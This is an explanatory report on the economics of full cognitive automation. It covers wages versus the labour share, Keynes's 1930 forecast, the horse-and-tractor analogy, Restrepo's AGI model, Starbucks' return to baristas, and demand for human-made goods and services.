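# Human work, income and meaning after AI automates cognitive work

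## The question and the terms it needs

Full cognitive automation means that AI can do every task of thinking, writing, planning and deciding at least as well as a person and at lower cost. No economy has reached it. Economists, sociologists and AI researchers study the prospect because most working-age households live mainly on wages, and because jobs also fill people's days, connect them with colleagues and give them some standing among their neighbours. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called benefits like these the latent benefits of work.

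Writers often mix up two questions. The first is whether anyone would still pay people to do things. The second is what would give people respect, company and a sense of purpose if nobody did.

If wages vanished but every household got a generous monthly cheque, people would have enough money but might still be miserable. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on people who live without ordinary jobs and report that unemployment does harm beyond the loss of income. They call purely material measures such as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "valuable but highly insufficient". But they also find that retirees who left work willingly are generally content, so the lack of a job cannot be the only cause of the harm.

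Even if paid work survives, the jobs might pay too little to live on, or they might provide an income but no respect because the people doing them think they are pointless. People could also have the other benefits of work without an income. A town could find excellent substitutes for the office in clubs, volunteering and sport, and still have no means of feeding its residents.

Policy proposals divide along this line. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an essay by Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy. Sperling wants governments to spend the revenue from AI-driven productivity on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services, instead of relying on cash to compensate people who lose work. Cash addresses only income, while Sperling's plan tries to address both problems, though it helps with the second only if workers and their neighbours regard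 the new jobs as real jobs.

### Wages and the labour share

Capital is productive property, such as machines, data centres, land and company shares, together with the income it earns. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. In a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel says the labour share has been roughly 60% for hundreds of years. Some economists think it has slipped in the past two or three decades, but Imas points out that accounting rules changed over the same period, which may explain the apparent fall.

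People often treat a falling labour share as another name for falling wages. It isn't. One line of arithmetic connects the two:

average wage = labour share × national income ÷ number of workers

So the average wage rises whenever income per worker grows faster than the labour share shrinks. Take an economy of ten workers, with prices held fixed:

| | National income | Total wages | Wage per worker | Income from capital | Labour share |
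|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 6 | 40 | 60% |
| Later | 1,000 | 120 | 12 | 880 | 12% |
| Much later | 100,000 | 240 | 24 | 99,760 | 0.24% |

By the last row, each worker earns four times as much as at the start, but the labour share has almost disappeared. If output keeps growing a hundredfold each time wages double, the share approaches zero while wages keep rising.

The table shows that this can happen, but not that it will. Wages could also fall outright. One argument that they would hold up relies on comparative advantage, the idea that a producer who gives up the least of other goods to make something can still find buyers for it, even if someone else makes everything faster.

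The wage determines whether a person can live by working. The labour share determines how much of the economy's income goes to workers, and therefore how much governments can raise by taxing pay. It also affects what a wage will buy once prices can change. A worker on 24 has to compete with owners on thousands for anything whose supply cannot grow, such as land in a pleasant city, and so could end up in a smaller flat even though their wage has quadrupled.

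Workers may not be poor even if the labour share is tiny. If the ten workers owned the capital in equal parts, each would have an income of 10,000, of which 24 came from work. Whether workers are poor then depends on who owns the capital or who can tax it.

Trammell's explanation for why the labour share has held up through two centuries of mechanisation is that nobody has yet completely automated anything. Even machine-made products depend on human labour throughout their supply chains. Trammell says that capital receives only about half of the value of computers and electronics made in the United States when every earlier stage of production is counted. If AI and robots could run an entire supply chain, that source of wages would disappear.

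Human-intrinsic goods would remain. These are goods or services that buyers value partly because a human provides them, such as a concert or a chess match between people. Imas calls the part of the economy that sells them the relational sector. How much people would spend there is disputed, and Imas complains that economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to estimate it.

The remaining term is status, a person's informal rank in the eyes of others. Because rank is relative, economic growth cannot raise everyone's status. Doubling everyone's income, for example, would leave every rank unchanged.

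### Keynes's forecast

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made that last point at the start of the Depression, in the best-known attempt to imagine an economy with little need for labour. According to Basu (2024), the text began as a lecture at a boys' school in Hampshire in 1928, and Keynes spent two years revising it.

Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, argued that the slump hid a longer trend of rising living standards. For some four thousand years before 1700, ordinary living standards were at most twice as high in good periods as in bad ones. Then capital and invention began to compound. Keynes reckoned that capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He predicted that by about 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be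 four to eight times as high, which implies annual growth of 1.4% to 2.1%. He expected "technological unemployment" as ways of saving labour outran new uses for it, but thought it would be temporary.

Keynes then divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He thought that relative needs might never be satisfied, but that absolute needs could be, and that people would then turn their energies to other things. He concluded that humanity might solve its economic problem, or nearly solve it, within a hundred years if there were no major wars or large increases in population.

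Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week mainly as a way to help people adjust to having less work to do. He thought people had worked for so long that most would still need some work to be content, so they should share whatever was left in three-hour shifts. People often misremember the fifteen hours as an estimate of how much labour the economy would need.

Keynes's growth forecast was about right. A Project Syndicate commentary (2014) judged developed countries to be about as rich as he had expected, despite a world war and considerable population growth. His forecast of leisure failed. The same commentary put the typical working week at about 40 hours, with no decline since the early 1980s. In the United States, private-sector employees averaged 34.4 hours a week in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), which is more than twice what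 Keynes had forecast for about three years later.

His own distinction suggests one possible reason. If people work partly to keep up with each other, getting richer together gives them no reason to stop. They may also like what a job provides besides money. Data on hours worked can't distinguish between these explanations. The failed prediction is also less reassuring about AI than it looks, because employers still wanted human labour throughout the past century, and full cognitive automation could remove that demand.

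Keynes was gloomy about the leisure itself. His evidence was the rich, who already had it and whom he called "our advance guard". He wrote that most of them had "failed disastrously" at living well without having to work. He thought the same of many wives of prosperous men, whose wealth had removed their traditional tasks without replacing them.

This was only Keynes's impression, with no figures behind it, and he added that the rest of humanity would manage better with practice. He also limited his criticism to people with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties", a qualification that people tend to forget. The damage may therefore have come from the missing ties rather than the money. Still, he was right to look for people who already lived in something like the predicted condition and see how they got on.

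### Work and AI in late 2026

AI is still some way from automating cognitive work. In software, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step jobs with little supervision) now regularly complete tasks that would take a skilled programmer a full day or longer. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) estimates from survey data that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May, up from 40.7% six months earlier, but that it was used in only 6.3% of working hours. The estimated time saved was 2.2% of all working hours, or about 45 minutes in an average American work week. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that a smaller share of US employees, 28%, use AI at least weekly.

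American employment is flat. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November than in October, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The drop is not statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' threshold for a monthly change is about 122,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but mainly because 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year, hourly pay rose 3% and prices rose 3.7%, so the average wage bought slightly less. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) puts the share of adults working or looking for work at 61.8%. It also quotes the economist Dean Baker, who thinks that with net immigration near zero, even slow job growth is enough to keep unemployment steady.

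The clearest signs of AI's effect on employment are among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026 and find no economy-wide displacement. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, mostly because firms are hiring fewer young people. The economists do not claim to have shown what caused this gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

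Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. This is compatible with the result from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who count young people in particular occupations. Fairlie and Wu count graduates with no job at all, and a graduate who fails to become a programmer may well find other work.

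Layoff counts suggest a still smaller effect. Goldman Sachs analysts put the job cuts attributed to AI since May 2023 at 208,000, or about one for every 800 people now employed in the United States (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). Such counts leave out people whom firms never hired. Irwin and Brown report an estimate that includes them, which finds that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The researchers behind that estimate warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

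### The premises, and what to ask of each case

This report takes full cognitive automation as a premise. None of these figures shows that it is coming, and some economists expect the effects of AI to be modest or gradual. Many writers also assume capable robots, which is a further assumption because a machine that can plan a kitchen may not be able to install one.

The debate usually takes three more things for granted: that people survive the arrival of such systems, that they stay in control of them and of their own governments, and that they have an income. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* is unusually open about the first two, assuming at the start that everyone is alive and that nobody lives under a "cyberpunk feudalist dystopia". Collier assumes the third less openly, reasoning that people will certainly be rich if robots can do all the ordinary work. Robots would make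 the economy rich, but any particular person would still need wages, ownership or a government's decision to become rich. In the last row of the table above, that decision covers nearly all of national income. Economic models don't explain how it would be made. Imas says the models he and Trammell use contain no political economy, meaning no account of who would have the power to tax capital or a reason to share the proceeds.

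Courtiers, lottery winners and laid-off factory hands have all lived without needed work. The first question about any such group is who paid them and why, because that reason may or may not exist in an automated economy.

It also matters whether people chose to be without work. Chan and colleagues identify choice as one of the main differences between contented retirees and unhappy unemployed people, and nobody would have a choice if AI made their labour worthless. The employment of those around them matters too. A person out of work in a town where everyone else has a job carries a stigma that might fade if the whole town were out of work, and Chan and colleagues expect the old norms about work to hurt most where automation is uneven.

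The hardest thing to establish is what earned people respect. Collier argues that, after money, the most important thing a job offers is the chance to gain respect for what one does rather than for one's connections or family. People without jobs still rank one another, perhaps by birth, loyalty to the group or skill at a game, and life at the bottom can be very different depending on the ranking.

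## Horses and engines: does comparative advantage protect wages?

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to fewer than 3 million in 1960. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that tractors supplied about 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. Farmers wanted more pulling power over this period, not less. The total rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, on roughly the same area of harvested cropland, and engines supplied all of the increase.

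Earlier machines had created work for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the economics of the comparison, gives two English examples. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much as a horse with a cart, yet canals did not reduce the total number of working horses, because cheap transport led people to ship far more goods. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Someone extrapolating from that record in 1900 would have expected the petrol engine to create work for horses too.

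The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that the human role in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased". He had already pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that the harvest per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses. Rising output per worker is therefore weak evidence that employers need workers more.

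His warning seemed plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, but not later, when unemployment fell and mostly stayed well below that level. Most economists now dismiss the comparison, usually by citing comparative advantage. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues called it "nonsensical" to suppose that robots could have a comparative advantage in everything. They are right about that, but it is a weaker reason to think wages are safe than they suggest.

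### A machine, a cook and the price of an hour

Suppose a machine can produce 100 reports or 50 meals an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 2 meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a report. So the person should cook. The two meals the person makes in an hour free the machine for 2/50 of an hour, or 2.4 minutes, in which it can write four reports instead of the one the person could have written.

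This much holds however good the machine becomes, provided its time has some other use. The person's pay is another matter. Nobody will pay the cook more for two meals than it costs to have the machine make them, so the cook can earn at most 2/50 of the price of a machine hour. Leaving out ingredients and kitchens, the limits are:

| | Machine hour costs $1,000 | Machine hour costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
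| Machine's cost per meal | $20 | $0.20 |
| Machine's cost per report | $10 | $0.10 |
| Most a person can earn per hour by cooking | $40 | $0.40 |
| Most a person can earn per hour by writing reports | $10 | $0.10 |

Cooking pays four times as much as writing in both columns, so the person's comparative advantage is the same. But $40 an hour is a decent wage and 40 cents is not. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worth making, but not that the worker can live on what it pays.

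The horse essay works through the same problem with a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles instead. If the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the daily cost of keeping the horse, the farmer does better without the horse.

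A wage of 40 cents an hour is a hardship only if some of what a person needs does not get cheaper too. Cheap machines lower the price of the goods they make, so an hour's cooking buys exactly two meals in both columns of the table. But if rent stays at $30 a day, the cook on $40 an hour earns it in 45 minutes, while the cook on 40 cents would need 75 hours.

Horses had some of this protection. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it, but farmers still replaced their horses. In the discussion under the essay, its author suggests that this happened because tractors did not lower the costs of shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time. Farmers had also found a more profitable use for the land that fed horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature farm horse needed the crops from about three acres a year, and that the country used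 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960. The builders of power plants and data centres could similarly outbid a worker on 40 cents an hour for land.

Wages can also fall when measured in the machines' own products, because most people need equipment to work. In a model sketched in the essay, investors put their money into either tools for people or robots that need no people, whichever yields more. On the usual assumption that two-thirds of the income from human-run production goes to labour, wages fall unless the tools improve at least a third as fast as the robots. If robots improved by 10% a year and tools for people by 2%, wages would fall by about 2% a year. One reader adds that workers can become less productive without getting worse at their jobs. Towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse, and an office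 staffed almost entirely by AIs might be just as awkward for the remaining human.

So the cook's wage depends on what keeps the price of a machine hour at $1,000. The relevant cost is what somebody else would pay for the hour, not the electricity it uses. That price stays high only while people want far more machine time than the world's chips and power stations can provide, in which case hiring the cook frees valuable machine time. Once firms can build machines as fast as customers want them, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of building and running one more.

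Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect roughly that sequence. In their simulations, computing power may earn very high returns while it is scarce, but after a possibly long adjustment it earns the same return as any other capital. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, argue that skilled people earn more than the minimum they would accept because their number can't be increased quickly. A firm can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power it uses, which removes the scarcity that now raises skilled people's pay.

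### Restrepo's model

The most careful attempt to work out where this ends is by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every kind of work if it gets enough computing power, which economists call compute. People and compute can each do any task:

work done = human labour + (compute ÷ α)

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour at that task. For an hour of the cook's labour, α is one twenty-fifth of a machine hour. Every α is finite, though some may be very large, and the stock of compute grows without limit.

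Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, maintaining infrastructure or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. If the amount stayed fixed, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows. His examples include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging and academic economics.

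All bottleneck work ends up automated, even where people have a comparative advantage. If AI specialised in some bottlenecks and left the rest to people, the limited number of people would keep their part of the work from growing, and that would limit total output. It is therefore worth using compute for those tasks too. Restrepo notes that the textbook theory of trade allows for this: when one country is far larger than the other, the larger country produces both goods, and its costs set the prices. In the same way, the machine's cost of making a meal sets the limit on the cook's pay, even though the cook has the comparative advantage in meals.

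In this model, people can still work alongside AI, and each earns the value of the compute they save in the task where they are hardest to replace. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than that, because otherwise it would be worth automating it. A job survives because so many people are available to do it, at such low pay, that compute is better used elsewhere.

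The labour share follows from the same logic. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck:

labour share = compute needed to replace all workers ÷ (that amount + all the compute in machines)

A thousand cooks do the work of 40 machines. Labour's share of income would be 50% in an economy with 40 machines and 1% in one with 4,000, but each cook would still earn the equivalent of two meals an hour in either case. As compute grows, labour's share approaches zero, and wages reach a ceiling instead of growing with the economy.

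Restrepo gives rough magnitudes in flops, or calculations per second. The world's computers can manage about 10²¹ and might one day reach 10⁵⁴, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains, but that is Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain. The total for eight billion brains would be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. The error doesn't affect the final labour share, which is practically zero on either figure, but it does affect the timing. On Lichtenberg's figure, computers already have a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, whereas on Restrepo's estimates their capacity would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times to match them.

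Even that is probably too optimistic for workers. Engineers built tractors without copying a horse's muscles, and a program that does a person's job may likewise need far less compute than the person's brain uses. If so, the ceiling on the person's wage is lower and takes effect sooner.

Restrepo also finds that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, which sounds like good news. Imagine that a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what such a group produced in the old economy. The rest of the economy loses output equal to what the group was earning. In an efficient economy no such move can raise total output, so the group must have been earning at least as much as it can make in the zone. As in the example of the cook's two meals, people won't work for less than they can produce on their own.

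The argument fails if the zone needs something that the AI economy also uses, such as land for farming. Restrepo accepts this but thinks the problem is limited, because AI will help expand the supply of land and energy, and because total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. He writes that we own those resources just as we own our labour, but tenants might object that they don't own the land they use.

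The result also concerns total wages, so some workers can lose badly, and it uses an economy with no compute as its starting point. In *Discussion*, a reply to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that the useful comparison is with today's partly automated economy, and that it is unclear whether workers would gain from there. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they add if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

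How wages change during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms automate each occupation's easiest tasks first, and workers move gradually to the harder ones. Pay in an occupation may dip for a while, but total wages rise. If know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and pay can rise or fall suddenly. When an occupation's last task is automated, pay drops at once to the value of the compute that the workers' labor saves, because they have no other task to move to. Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like this uneven path.

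Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, dispute the premise. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to check it and take responsibility for it. They say that having AI check AI gives false confidence, because the checker may share the other system's blind spots. If they are right, full cognitive automation is further off than it looks, because checking is cognitive work and people would still be better at part of it. That advantage would not help people much once AI could check reliably, except where the law or customers required a human to be accountable. They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because firms are automating the junior jobs in which people learn to check.

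### While robots are scarce

Full cognitive automation does not include manual work. Suppose the machine in the example can write 100 reports an hour but cannot cook. The limit of 2/50 of a machine hour disappears, and the price of a meal depends on what diners will pay and cooks will accept. AI should help the cooks by planning menus, ordering supplies and training beginners. But everyone who used to write reports may now want to cook, which would push cooks' pay down.

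The note *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's equations to this situation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, often take far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough compute relative to the supply, people keep doing them for a long time and the labour share stays above zero. It stays there permanently only if some of these tasks cannot be automated or compute stops growing.

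Thompson and colleagues give reasons to expect a long wait. Ordinary processors improved in performance per dollar by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They acknowledge that the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of those tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating fell by half every year.

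The pay of building workers in 2026 is indirect evidence that robots able to do construction work are still scarce. Lichtenberg reports that construction workers on American data centres earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32% more than those on other sites, and that some electricians make $260,000. Electrical work accounts for an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data centre. The companies paying these wages have the best access to AI of any employers, and they would presumably use robots if robots could wire a building cheaply.

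Only a small share of workers could move into these jobs, though. According to the same article, 300,000 new electricians will be needed over the next decade, plus replacements for 200,000 who will retire. Together that is about one job for every 330 people now employed in the United States. The premium also depends on a building boom, and the electricians are building more compute, which in Restrepo's model eventually brings their own wages down to the ceiling.

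Horses also kept some work that machines could not yet do. Early tractors were huge, and farmers could plough with them but not weed between rows of growing crops. A 1915 sales booklet, quoted in the horse essay, assured farmers that some horses would always be needed for "the light jobs". In 1924 a manufacturer brought out a tractor that could work between the rows. Olmstead and Rhode report that general-purpose models like it made up 38% of tractor sales by 1935 and 85% by 1940. Horses kept some farm work for decades, but their share kept shrinking. In 1940, 53% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and neither animal. Csorba (1959) found in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that about a third of farms still used work animals in 1956, but two-thirds of those used them on fewer than ten days in the year.

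### How far people resemble horses

The collapse in the number of horses is the least useful part of the comparison, because employers do not control how many people there are the way farmers controlled how many horses there were. When the work disappeared, farmers stopped replacing their horses. According to Csorba, slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, though by 1956 almost half were becoming animal feed. For people, the equivalent of the horses' decline would be a fall in what their work can earn.

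People can also learn new jobs, which is the usual explanation for why they have done better than horses so far. That ability would no longer help under full cognitive automation, because AI would be at least as good at the new jobs and would presumably learn them faster.

The remaining differences between people and horses, such as the ability to own property, have little to do with skill. A horse owned nothing, so it ate only as long as its owner thought it worth feeding. A person with a paid-off house and a share of the data centres could get by on a wage of 40 cents an hour. But Lichtenberg quotes an estimate by Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

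Leontief argued that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can also vote, which he thought was the decisive difference. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up family incomes, so that people would share both the remaining work and the income from the machines. American manufacturing workers had cut their average week from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s as their pay rose, but the decline then stopped, and he did not expect the market to restart it. The vote gives people an advantage that horses lacked, but only while governments answer to voters, and the political power of AI's owners that worries Thompson and colleagues would put that in doubt.

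Finally, people buy things and horses did not, but this difference does not by itself protect human incomes. People sometimes argue that companies would have no customers left if those incomes collapsed, but companies could still sell to a small number of owners, governments, or other companies building more data centres. People who have lost their wages and own nothing can support other people's jobs through their spending only if they have an income from somewhere else.

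People can offer each other the fact of being human, and horses have kept more value simply as horses than one might expect. The United States had 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, about a fifth of the 1918 farm total, and Olmstead and Rhode note that almost all of them were kept for recreation. Their owners supported them from their own incomes because they liked having them around.

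## Starbucks: will customers keep paying for human service?

In 2022 Starbucks began installing the Siren System, equipment meant to prepare drinks and food faster. It was also cutting staff in its stores, hoping that machines would make up for the lost workers. In spring 2025 its new chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that this had not worked, BusinessWorld reported. He stopped the rollout, hired more baristas and asked them to write notes on customers' cups.

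North American sales at existing stores fell 1% in the first three months of 2025. Cansler (2026), in *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan*, writes that by autumn 2026 the company had reported five straight quarters of growth. Durbin (2026), in *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot*, puts American growth in the latest quarter at 7.7%. Warnick and Dahlstrom (2026), writing on the company's website, say that customers are responding to "human connection" as well as good coffee.

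Imas opens his case for the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* with this story. A cup of coffee is a highly standardised product, and the technology to make it with fewer people has existed for years. He reasons that if Starbucks does better with more baristas, other businesses may also find that customers want to be served by a person.

The retreat was smaller than it sounds, though. Niccol mostly cancelled an expansion of the Siren System, which was in fewer than 10% of the American stores that Starbucks runs itself, according to CBS News' *Starbucks' latest strategic pivot involves less automation, more baristas*. He also kept the software that sets the order in which baristas make drinks. Customer Experience Dive reports that more than 80% of company-run cafes met a four-minute service target after that software arrived. In *Message from Brian*, Niccol (2025) credits faster service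 to a package that includes longer staff hours, larger rosters and the queueing software, so it is hard to say how much the extra staff contributed.

Starbucks made many other changes at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that it cut the menu by 30% and gave baristas an AI assistant. Durbin mentions popular autumn drinks and two rounds of closures covering nearly 900 stores. Closing weak stores can raise average sales at the remaining ones, especially if the closed stores' customers move to a nearby branch.

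The sales figures also have several possible explanations. Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026) reports that worldwide sales at existing stores grew by 7.2%, with spending per order up 5.2% and the number of orders up only 1.8%. Cansler reports that the finance chief named pricing and delivery among the reasons for larger orders, and delivery customers never meet the barista. Most contact at the stores is brief too. Fortune (2025) quotes Niccol as saying that 70% of orders come from people who use the drive-through or order ahead on their phones.

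Starbucks seems to have been able to afford the extra staff. Grams (2026) says in *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off* that the company has invested more than $500 million in its coffeehouse workers since the turnaround began, a little over 1% of one year's revenue. Restaurant Dive reports that the operating margin fell to 8.2% in early 2025, partly because of the added labour. By the latest quarter it was 10.8%.

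It is unclear whether customers are paying for human company or for a shorter queue. The baristas who went on strike in November 2025 wanted more colleagues partly because customers were waiting too long. If customers are paying for speed, a faster machine would serve them just as well, and Starbucks plans to test AI that helps baristas enter drive-through orders. A better test would be to put an equally fast machine beside the barista, charge less for its coffee and see which queue people join. Starbucks shows that, with the machines available in 2025, people with some machines can outperform fewer people with more machines. It would be much harder for people to compete with full cognitive automation combined with capable robots.

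### From cheap goods to human service

Imas's argument does not depend on the Starbucks example. AI lowers the price of everything machines can make, so the same income buys more, and people spend some of what they save on other things. What they buy depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, the good takes a growing share of the budget as income rises. Imas expects many of the goods with high elasticities to be human-intrinsic, so spending and jobs would move to the relational sector.

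Suppose a household spends 20 of its 100 on human service, and its income then grows while prices stay fixed:

| Household income | Spent on human service, elasticity of 1 | Spent on human service, elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 200 | 40 (20%) | 57 (28%) |
| 400 | 80 (20%) | 160 (40%) |
| 3,200 | 640 (20%) | 3,620 (113%) |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the share doubles when income quadruples. The last row is impossible, because the household would spend more than it has. An elasticity above one must therefore eventually fall towards one, so we can't predict the budget of a household thirty times richer from the elasticities economists measure today.

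A second effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, works in the same direction. If machines make shirts cheaper every year but nurses still need as much time with each patient, nursing becomes more expensive relative to shirts. If patients don't cut back much as the relative price rises, nursing takes a larger share of spending. People usually bring up this effect to complain about hospital bills and school fees, but Imas regards it as good news, since the money goes to people whose jobs haven't been automated.

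Farming is the standard precedent. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although the country produces far more food. People can eat only so much, so as they grew richer they spent more of their money on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who modelled how households change what they buy as they get richer, and fitted the model to the historical shift between farming, manufacturing and services. The economists attribute over 75% of the shift to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices.

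This is good evidence that growth changes what people want, but weaker evidence that they want to be served by humans. "Services" in such data include banking, software and insurance, and until recently most services needed human workers whether or not customers cared. A family that spent more on tax advice as it grew richer may just have wanted lower taxes, and if so would happily get the advice from an AI.

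In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 Consumer Expenditure Survey, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and original art and pay people to cook for them. Joachim Hubmer's household data also show that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods, though he finds that technology has pushed the labour share down. Trammell replies to Imas that new products will also compete for the money people have to spend as they get richer.

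The decline of craft work looks like a counterexample. People became much richer after industrialisation, yet hand weavers and furniture makers lost most of their trade to factories. Imas answers that most households were still too poor to turn down a cheap factory shirt that kept them just as warm. Once basic goods cost almost nothing, he expects demand to shift back to shirts made by people. He may be right, but the best-known historical episode can't support his forecast, because by his account the stage he describes has hardly begun.

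### Why exclusivity might need a human

Imas's own experiments also address why demand for human work should keep growing when people already have plenty. He borrows the idea of mimetic desire from the French thinker René Girard, who argued that people want things partly because others want them. Like Keynes's relative needs, a desire to have what others lack might never be satisfied.

Imas and the economist Kristóf Madarász measured how much people would pay for a product, and then how much they would pay after learning that some others, picked at random, would have no chance to get it. The amount roughly doubled for the same product. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off, and the random exclusion gave them no reason to think the product was better.

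The result concerns exclusion, but machine-made goods can be exclusive too. A company could have a robot make a single chair and then destroy the design. To connect exclusivity with human labour, Imas cites auctions he ran with Graelin Mandel. Participants bid for physical art prints after reading how much AI had been involved in making them and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but only 21% to the value of AI-made ones.

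Imas attributes this to people seeing anything made by AI as reproducible, however many copies exist. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) report in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* that, in the same research, even slight AI involvement lowered the value by a lot. An artist who used AI to save time might therefore lose much of the premium for human-made work.

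The auctions show a real preference for human-made work, with money at stake, but AI-made work still gets almost half as much gain from exclusivity. Art is probably the most favourable market for human workers, since buyers have cared for centuries about who made it, so it would be risky to apply the 44% to haircuts or physiotherapy. The bidders also grew up when people made nearly all art, and their children may feel differently.

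Imas claims that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of rich economies, and that this will keep the labour share from falling to zero. He is more cautious than some readers of his essay, and says the share may well shrink. Wages could still rise if it does. But he does not put a number on "substantial", and his examples of rising demand all involve buyers with money to spend. He also worries about poorer countries that live by making commodities for richer ones.

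### Status, habit and the law

Alfano and Maffettone (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A world without work?*, where they imagine a machine that gives everyone any product free. Expensive trainers would no longer impress anyone, because everyone could have them. People would still want to rank above their neighbours, and Alfano and Maffettone expect them to compete for other people's time, one of the few things still scarce. For example, they could show status by serving a dinner that took a cook all day to make.

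The cook needs a reason to work, since the machine already provides everything else. The reward would be the ability to buy other people's time, and Alfano and Maffettone think this exchange would be complicated enough to need money and a labour market. People in their story still work, but nobody depends on it for a living. Because they assume goods are free, they explain only why people might keep working, not how people would support themselves without wages.

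Their argument also depends on status-seekers choosing human time over other scarce things. Alfano and Maffettone mention Van Gogh's paintings, whose number cannot grow. A rich person could spend everything on paintings and beachfront land without employing anyone. People can also compete for status without buying anything, by winning at a sport or holding office in a club. And human time confers status only if other people can recognise it. Alfano and Maffettone note that a British shirtmaker sells embroidered initials for shirts that are not handmade, so customers can already buy the look of a handmade shirt without much of the labour.

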